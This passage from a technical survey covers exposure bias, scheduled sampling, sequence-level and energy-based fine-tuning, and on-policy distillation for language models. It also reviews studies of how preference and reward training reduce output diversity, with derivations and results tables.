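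Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to this constant factor in general, even for simple linear models. The proof does not rule out improvements such as a factor of $\sqrt H$. For linear models with a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about $H/K$. The algorithm is efficient only if $K$ stays fixed as texts get longer.

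These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much quality today's language models lose in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether distance to the best available model is a meaningful measure for pretraining, where even the best model may be far from the distribution of all human text.

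## Training on the model's own outputs and on scores for whole sequences

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes written by people and generating from the model's own prefixes, which may contain errors. Label bias is a separate problem that comes from how the model normalizes its scores. Training a left-to-right tagger on its own predictions does not remove label bias, because the tagger still cannot use later words to lower the score of an earlier tag. A translation model that reads the whole source sentence has no label bias in the strict sense, but it may continue badly after a kind of error that its training data never contained.

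Write $p$ for the data distribution, $q$ for the model and $s_t$ for the prefix at step $t$. Teacher forcing minimizes the left-hand sum, while the right-hand sum measures the error during generation:

$$\sum_t\mathbb E_{s_t\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_t\mathbb E_{s_t\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

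Both sums are zero for a perfect model, whose prefixes have the same distribution as human ones. Exposure bias can therefore only amplify errors that a model already makes. It also cannot explain an error at the first token, such as an empty translation, because the model has not generated anything yet.

### How much errors grow during generation

Suppose the average error per token on human-written prefixes is $\epsilon$. The total error over $T$ tokens is $T\epsilon$ if mistakes do not affect later tokens, but it can reach $T^2\epsilon$ if one mistake can lead to errors in every later token. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) takes these bounds from research on imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions.

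They had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the true distribution. The table shows how far the total error exceeded $T\epsilon$.

| Decoding | Extra error | Repeated four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
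| Sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.94 | 49% | 22% |

Arora and colleagues call the growth of the total error nearly quadratic, but an excess of 70% means the total is only 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation. The upper bound would allow it to be hundreds of times as large for texts of this length. They also conclude that accumulated error probably causes repetition. Repetition could equally cause the error, since a loop creates prefixes that are rare in human text, and both GPT-2 models are unreliable on such prefixes.

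He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found a much smaller effect. If exposure bias is serious, a model should continue human-written prefixes much better than prefixes it generated itself. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia text, gave it prefixes of both kinds, 20 to 60 tokens long, and sampled the next 20 tokens. Automatic scores for quality and diversity differed by about 1% or less between the two kinds of prefix, and the gap did not grow with prefix length. Human raters saw a gap of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fit the context.

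The test can detect damage, because scrambling the words of the human prefixes created a gap of 6% to 10% in BLEU. The gap shrank as the model wrote more text, so the model partly recovered from the scrambled prefixes. However, He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its prefix would pass the test perfectly.

The two studies use texts of different lengths and measure error differently. Arora and colleagues use a KL divergence, which a few badly predicted tokens can dominate, while He and colleagues use measures with a fixed maximum. Exposure bias may well be minor in short sampled passages and larger in long texts.

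The clearest example of divergence from real data growing over long outputs comes from outside ordinary text. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a model that generates sequences of trading messages. The divergence between generated and real sequences grew 3.1-fold between the first and last 25 messages of a 500-message output, while the divergence among real sequences stayed flat.

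*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how a language model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. The models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total, and the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were no less sensitive, but models that reason before answering were unaffected. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record contained no errors, so length alone caused some of the decline.

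A model can make more errors after earlier ones even without a mismatch between training and use. A person who has made many arithmetic mistakes is likely to make more, so even a perfect model of human text would assign a higher probability to further mistakes after text that already contains many.

Even a small error rate matters over a long sequence if the model can't recover from its errors. A model that is 99% accurate at every step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that such calculations assume independent errors, whereas a Transformer can read its earlier output and sometimes recover.

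*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that errors growing with text length probably come from the network design, the data or the optimization, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. This agrees with the theorem that maximum likelihood's error does not depend on length when one of the available models is exactly right.

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, puts some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. At each position, the program does the following:

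1. The model predicts the next token from the current prefix, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the reference token.
2. With probability $\epsilon$, the program adds the reference token to the prefix. Otherwise it adds a token sampled from the model's prediction.
3. The program moves to the next position and repeats these steps with the new prefix.

(Here $\epsilon$ is a setting, not an error rate.) Over the course of training, $\epsilon$ falls from 1, which is teacher forcing, toward 0.

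The method keeps the reference's next word as the target even when the prefix has changed. Suppose the data contain only "he is" and "they are", in equal numbers. If the reference is "they are" and the model samples "he", the loss trains the model to write "are" after "he".

Huszár shows what this does to the optimum. For two tokens $x_1$ and $x_2$, scheduled sampling minimizes

$$\begin{aligned}D={}&\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_1)\,\|\,q(x_1)\big)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E_{z\sim p(x_1)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_2\mid z)\,\|\,q(x_2\mid z)\big)\\&+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{z\sim q(x_1)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_2)\,\|\,q(x_2\mid z)\big)\end{aligned}$$

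The last term contains $p(x_2)$ instead of $p(x_2\mid z)$ because the model does not see the first token of the reference, and the token $z$ it does see is unrelated to the target. If the model already predicts the first token correctly, the best prediction for the second is

$$q(x_2\mid z)=\epsilon\,p(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,p(x_2)$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, the model generates "is" after "he" 75% of the time and "are" 25% of the time. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the verb becomes independent of the pronoun, and half of all outputs are ungrammatical. More data would not help, because these probabilities minimize the loss.

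Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a network to learn which tokens are common at each position and to ignore the preceding text. Such a model recovers easily from mistakes because its predictions don't depend on earlier tokens. The method still contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image captioning competition. Huszár suspects it worked there because training stopped long before it reached the optimum.

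### Minimizing the expected loss of whole outputs

A program can avoid outdated token targets by letting the model finish its output and then scoring the result. Let $\Delta(y,y^*)$ be the loss of an output $y$ given the reference $y^*$, for example one minus a sentence-level BLEU score. Minimum risk training minimizes the expected loss:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,y^*)$$

Its gradient is also an expectation over the model's outputs:

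$$\nabla R(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\Delta(y,y^*)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The metric does not have to be differentiable, so any score can be used. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, estimates this gradient from samples. It usually subtracts a baseline $b$, such as the average loss of other samples, from the loss $\Delta$, which gives the estimate $(\Delta-b)\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Training then raises the probability of outputs better than the baseline and lowers that of worse ones. The baseline reduces random variation in the estimate without changing its average, as long as it does not depend on the sampled output.

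In neural machine translation, minimum risk training usually takes a small set of candidates and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose three candidates have rescaled probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. The expected loss is 0.46. Only the second candidate has a lower loss than that, so training makes it more probable and the other two less probable.

The expected loss has a different optimum from maximum likelihood. With unlimited capacity, the best model gives all its probability to the output with the lowest average loss over the possible references, which is the output that minimum Bayes risk decoding tries to find. If $\Delta$ only measures exact match, this output is the mode of the data, and in the earlier example with 100 specific replies the model would always answer "I don't know". A metric that gives partial credit would favor a specific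 reply, but the model would still give the same one every time.

### Small gains in translation and a dispute about their cause

Edunov and colleagues compared several such losses in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018). With a network like Wiseman and Rush's, minimum risk training raised BLEU on German–English translation from 23.9 to 26.7, a slightly larger gain than beam-search optimization gave. With a stronger convolutional network, it improved on token-level training with label smoothing only from about 32.2 to 32.8, and the other sequence-level losses scored close to that. On the larger English–French task, sequence-level training reached 41.5 BLEU, on par with the best systems of the time.

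In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Choshen and colleagues questioned whether such gains come from the metric. They proved that the common version of minimum risk training, which rescales probabilities over a few samples, does not minimize the expected loss. When they gave every translation the same reward in REINFORCE, instead of one based on BLEU, the BLEU score improved almost as much.

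A constant reward contains no information about quality, but it can still sharpen the model's distribution. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%. Sampling the common token raises its logit by 0.1 times the step size, and sampling the rare one raises its logit by 0.9 times the step size. These changes cancel on average. But in a single run, random changes add up, and the steps shrink as one token approaches certainty, so the model tends to get stuck on that token, which is likely to be the common one. A sharper distribution can improve BLEU because it produces fewer improbable words.

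Choshen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning rarely promotes a correct token unless that token already ranks near the top. A token with a probability of one in a million almost never appears in a sample, so training almost never rewards it.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested more settings, including adaptation to new kinds of text, and report evidence against the claim that the reward matters little. Their results depended on both how widely the model explored and how they scaled the reward. Wang and Sennrich (2020) found that minimum risk training reduced hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) on text unlike the training data, a benefit that average BLEU can hide.

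These findings are compatible because sharpening can explain a half-point gain in a model that already translates well, while a model that often fails has more room to improve from an informative reward.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

A single score per output provides little information about what was good or bad in it, and it doesn't reward variety. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) propose energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which trains a model to produce completions that, on average, resemble human ones in many features at once.

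A feature map $\phi$ turns a context $c$ and a completion $y$ into a long vector. To compute it, a frozen copy of the original model reads the text, and the program collects the internal activations at the last token from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the network's depth. Write $\mu_\theta(c)$ for the average feature vector of the model's completions of $c$, and $\mu(c)$ for that of human completions. The feature-matching loss is the squared distance between the two, averaged over contexts:

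$$L_{\text{FM}}=\mathbb E_c\,\|\mu_\theta(c)-\mu(c)\|^2$$

The data usually contain only one completion per context, so $\mu(c)$ is unknown. Replacing it with the features of that completion raises the loss by the variance of the human features. This variance does not depend on the model, so the gradient stays the same.

If completions were single tokens and each token had its own feature, the loss would be the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. In the "she left" example, that is 0.165² + 0.055² + 0.110², or 0.042. This loss is zero only when the model's probabilities are correct. That is also true for longer completions if the features are rich enough to distinguish any two distributions. Jelassi and colleagues assume that their features nearly meet this condition.

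#### The reward and the update

The program samples $n$ completions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ per context. Let $f_j$ be the feature vector of $\hat y_j$, and $f^*$ that of the human completion. The reward for $\hat y_j$ is

$$r_j=2f_j\cdot f^*-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}f_j\cdot f_k$$

The first term rewards similarity to the reference, and the second penalizes similarity to the other samples. In the single-token case, the average reward for a token is twice the difference between its true probability and the model's. The reward is −0.33 for "home", which the model overuses, +0.11 for "early" and +0.22 for "yesterday". All three rewards would be zero if the model's probabilities were correct. Without the second term, the model would learn to write "home" every time.

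Training then follows the REINFORCE gradient, here with the sign for a loss:

$$\nabla L_{\text{FM}}\approx-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-b_j)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\hat y_j\mid c)$$

The baseline $b_j$ is the average reward of the other samples. Those rewards also depend on $\hat y_j$, so the program first recalculates them without $\hat y_j$. Jelassi and colleagues optionally add the ordinary cross-entropy with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.03 or 0.1.

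The version Jelassi and colleagues use in their main experiments departs from this theory. It whitens the features, rescaling them so that no direction dominates, but estimates the scaling from only four samples. According to a lemma in the paper, any two different samples then have a similarity of zero, so the second term penalizes only exact duplicates. They also normalize the first term, and they acknowledge that the resulting update does not minimize any explicit loss.

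EBFT's name comes from a theoretical variant that penalizes moving away from the original model. The optimum of this variant multiplies the original probabilities by $\exp(-E)$, as in the residual energy-based model of Deng and colleagues. But EBFT changes the generator itself, so it needs no energy network or partition function to generate text.

#### Sampling from many points of a text at once

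Generating one completion at a time would be slow, so the program starts many completions from the same training text:

1. It marks a starting point every 8 tokens. A text of 1,024 tokens provides 127 contexts, each of which includes all the text before its starting point.
2. One pass through the network generates the next token for all 127 completions. An attention mask lets each completion use its own context and its own earlier tokens, but no other completion.
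3. After eight passes, every completion has eight tokens. With four samples per context, one text yields 508 completions.
4. The frozen network computes the features of these completions and of the corresponding human text in batches.

The model trains on at most eight tokens of its own output before returning to human text. For translation, the completions are four tokens long, and a new one starts every two tokens.

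#### Results on coding and translation

Jelassi and colleagues compare EBFT to supervised fine-tuning and to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards outputs that pass an automatic check. For coding, the check was whether a program passed all its unit tests, and for translation, the reward was the BLEU score. The coding table shows averages over three benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

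| Training | Cross-entropy on held-out text | Solved, greedy | Solved at least once in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

EBFT matched RLVR without running any unit tests. It can also train on raw code that has no tests, and there it solved 54.8% of problems with greedy decoding, compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning. RLVR did slightly better than EBFT, 53.1% to 52.4%, on programming languages other than Python, none of which were in the training data.

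For translation, the researchers used Llama-3.2-1B and measured quality with BLEU and with COMET, a trained network that predicts human ratings.

| Training | Cross-entropy on held-out text | COMET, greedy | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.870 | 0.644 | 7.4 | 23.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.782 | 0.717 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| RLVR | 2.454 | 0.697 | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR | 2.311 | 0.724 | 19.5 | 26.9 |
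| EBFT | 1.670 | 0.725 | 18.2 | 28.3 |

RLVR had higher greedy BLEU than supervised fine-tuning but a lower score when only the best of 16 samples counted, as one would expect from the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues described. EBFT improved greedy BLEU without lowering the best-of-16 score.

Surprisingly, EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes cross-entropy directly. Even without the added cross-entropy term, EBFT reached about 0.25 on coding. Both methods train the same network, so the difference comes from how training proceeded, not from what the network can represent. The methods also used different amounts of computation. One pass through the coding data took half an hour with supervised fine-tuning, about 28 hours on two processors with RLVR and about 36 hours with an unoptimized version of EBFT.

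The evidence that EBFT reduces exposure bias is indirect. EBFT had a lower feature-matching loss than supervised fine-tuning at every length tested, and its advantage grew for completions well beyond eight tokens. But the loss grows with length even for a perfect model, because longer human completions vary more.

It is also unclear how much of the gains comes from the meaning captured by the features. A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse, and one with 7 billion parameters did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter copy. The gains held for generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The experiments do not test whether open-ended text becomes less generic.

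### On-policy distillation

Scheduled sampling fails because the reference no longer fits a changed prefix. On-policy distillation gets a new target from a teacher, usually a larger or more specialized model. The student, which is the model in training, writes a response, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every prefix of that response. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

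where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. If the student writes "he", a good teacher recommends "is", whatever the original reference was.

By the chain rule, this sum is the reverse KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. The teacher's probabilities are known, unlike the true probabilities of human text, so training can minimize this divergence directly.

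*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes the method as reinforcement learning in which the reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A long response therefore gets thousands of rewards, whereas a unit test would give it only one. If the teacher has the true probabilities in the "she left" example, the reward is −0.29 for "home", +0.20 for "early" and +0.80 for "yesterday".

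Computing the full divergence requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two shortcuts, using only the sampled token or using a small set of tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's 16 most probable tokens. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant that combines several specialist teachers by sending each prompt to the teacher for its subject.

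The method is now commonly used after pretraining. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

Distilled students often end up with less varied output, and *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) traces this mainly to the reverse KL divergence. Its experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems and varied both the divergence and the source of the responses. With every teacher, the reverse divergence lowered the student's entropy and the forward divergence raised it. Training on the student's own responses raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. A developer can therefore train on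 the student's own prefixes and still choose the forward divergence to keep more variety, though each result comes from a single run.

The teacher must also make useful predictions on text it did not write. A student's faulty solution may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as to the student, and if both would continue the mistake in the same way, the loss is zero. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must check the teacher's reliability on the student's responses. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also tests a variant in which the teacher first receives a correct solution.

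Training on the student's own prefixes does not remove the worst-case growth of errors either. The lower bound that Rohatgi and colleagues prove for methods that fit one step at a time also covers methods in which the teacher advises the student on the student's own outputs. The bound applies when no available student can match the teacher exactly, as is usual when a small model learns from a large one.

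### What the methods need besides reference text

All the methods in the table need samples from the model during training. The last column gives the optimum for a model with unlimited capacity.

| Method | Further requirements | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | none | a mixture that ignores part of the prefix |
| Minimum risk training, REINFORCE | a metric for whole outputs | the output with the best average score |
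| RLVR | a verifier, such as unit tests | any distribution over outputs that pass |
| EBFT | a frozen feature network | the data distribution, if the features are rich enough and without the changes used in practice |
| On-policy distillation | a teacher's token probabilities | the teacher's distribution |

RLVR and on-policy distillation don't need reference outputs, because they use a verifier or a teacher instead. But sampling is only useful if the model already writes plausible text. In the translation experiments of Jelassi and colleagues, RLVR reached a COMET score of 0.697 without supervised fine-tuning beforehand and 0.724 with it. EBFT depended less on this preparation, scoring 0.725 without it and 0.734 with it, but it too started from a model trained by maximum likelihood.

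## Why preference and reward training can make output generic again

Sampling avoids a generic mode as long as the model's distribution is as varied as human text. But current chat models often give similar answers even with sampling. After pretraining, developers train these models in up to three more stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, still maximizes likelihood. Preference training then raises the probability of responses that people rate highly, and reinforcement learning does the same for responses that pass an automatic check. These last two stages have a different optimum from maximum likelihood, and it can concentrate probability on a much narrower range of responses than the data does.

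### The optimum of reward training

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for a response $y$ to a given prompt, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this stage. Training usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

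$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We can confirm this by solving the formula for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the second term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=p^*$.

The partition function $Z$ sums over all possible responses, so $p^*$ is a globally normalized, energy-based model. The network being trained is locally normalized but reads the whole prompt, so in principle it can represent $p^*$ exactly. Blondel and colleagues describe this stage as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, so a network that cannot match $p^*$ may drop responses that are less common under $p^*$.

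Every response that $p_{\text{ref}}$ can produce keeps some probability under $p^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, the loss of variety after such training. But the remaining probability can be tiny. With $\beta=0.1$, if a response earns 0.5 less reward than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 148.

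In the earlier example with 100 specific replies, "I don't know" keeps its 3% probability if all responses get the same reward, because $p^*$ then equals $p_{\text{ref}}$. If it gets 0.2 more than the others, for instance because it is never wrong, its probability rises to 19%. If it gets less because raters dislike it, its probability falls.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Any distribution over the highest-reward responses is then optimal, but training favors those that are already more likely. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, a wrong answer has 20%, and only correct answers earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8. Each answer's logit changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and this average, times the step size. The changes are therefore +0.12, +0.04 and −0.16 times the step size, so the more common correct answer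 gains most even though both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward and argues that the KL penalty only opposes it.

### When raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that rewards favor common text because people do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true quality $r$ plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

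$$R(y)=r(y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Inserting this into the optimum gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among responses of equal quality, training therefore raises each probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescales. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature over whole responses. If raters consider all 101 replies equally good, a bonus of $\alpha=\beta$ is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 and raises the share of "I don't know" from 3% to 8.7%, even under plain sampling. With $\alpha=3\beta$, equivalent to a temperature of 0.25, the share is 47.8%, and with $\alpha=5\beta$ it is 89.7%.

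To measure $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ as $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with another.

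These estimates support a bias toward typical text, but they don't show how strong its effect is. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect real differences in quality. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the derivation gives a power of 6.7. If the bonus depends on the per-token average instead, the power for a 100-token response is only 1.06.

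### How similar chat models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions based on real user requests and sampled 50 responses per question from each model. They converted the responses to embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

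Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a suitable baseline. Responses to unrelated questions have a similarity of about 0.11, but two responses to the same question share a topic and a format. Even same-question responses that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method meant to increase variety. The responses therefore still show some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggests.

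Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The metaphors for time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study can test this without a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

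Poetry allows a rough comparison with human writing. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 instruction-tuned models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of a model's word occurrences, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in 1,442 published human poems. Part of this gap comes from sample size, because a larger collection contains more different words and its top 1% therefore includes more of them. The models also differed in the words they used most and used many rare ones, so their vocabulary was wider than their typical poems suggest.

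### Base models and their post-trained versions

Researchers compare versions of the same model to find out whether post-training causes the similarity. West and Potts (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 and several post-trained versions in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common. Post-training thus strengthened an existing preference, as the formula for typicality bias predicts. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the difference, so sharpening is probably not the whole explanation.

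The models also played games in which a predictable player loses, against a program that knew the probabilities of their next move. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
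| All post-training stages (Tulu) | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In a small poetry contest on four topics, human raters judged a base model's poem the most original every time, but never the most pleasant. The raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems over original ones.

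Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" version learns to reason before answering, the "Instruct" version answers directly, and the "RL-Zero" versions skip the first two stages. The table shows the change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

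| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum-likelihood training. The Think version learned from responses written by two other language models. A model that fits such uniform data well produces uniform output, even without a typicality bonus. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some diversity from more varied data, but preference training then reduced that diversity again. RL-Zero kept its diversity but was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems compared with 93% for Think.

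Other studies attribute more of the lost diversity to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. After post-training, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news. Diversity in meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.24 after DPO. When the supervised fine-tuning used news data instead, diversity was 0.30 with or without DPO. These results suggest that which training stage reduces diversity depends on the data as well as the objective.

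Chat templates may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the templates' role markers and other special tokens make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

### Less variety or fewer mistakes

A base model's responses vary partly because many of them are wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared only the correct responses on six tasks. In one set of programming problems, the loss of diversity among correct responses was less than 10% of the loss among all responses, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% in a test of following exact instructions.

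Repeated sampling becomes less useful when a model's correct answers become less varied. Majority voting over 16 answers to grade-school math problems raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. On MATH-Algebra, however, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that were both about 49% accurate. Voting added 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers and 7 for the other.

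In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference training can increase useful diversity. They gave Llama models 108 open-ended programming tasks and generated 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their results differed on any input. By this measure, models trained on preferences or rewards produced more diverse output than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone.

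The increase came from having more valid programs. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the models with supervised fine-tuning alone. For example, one model might produce 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, while a second produces 28 valid programs of 16 kinds. The second model repeats itself more, but it is more useful to someone who wants many ideas.

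Shypula and colleagues found the same overall increase across 100 creative writing tasks, where a language model judged quality and similarity. This result depends on how the model scores quality. If it favors typical text, as the raters do, it will undervalue unusual stories.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The most probable reply is then a list, which can be varied even if the model's distribution is very sharp. If the list has no repeats and a program picks one entry at random, a single reply such as "I don't know" can make up at most 20% of the results.

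This raised automatic diversity scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes. The table shows human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, of how much the outputs in a pair differed from each other.

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

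Asking for five jokes gave almost all of the improvement for jokes, while for poems and stories most of it came from asking for probabilities. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on poems written by successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO. With the new request, it stayed at about 30% throughout. The post-trained model could therefore still produce much of the variety that it no longer showed with ordinary requests.

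This result counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at generation time cannot restore diversity on their own. They tested only one such change, stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered.

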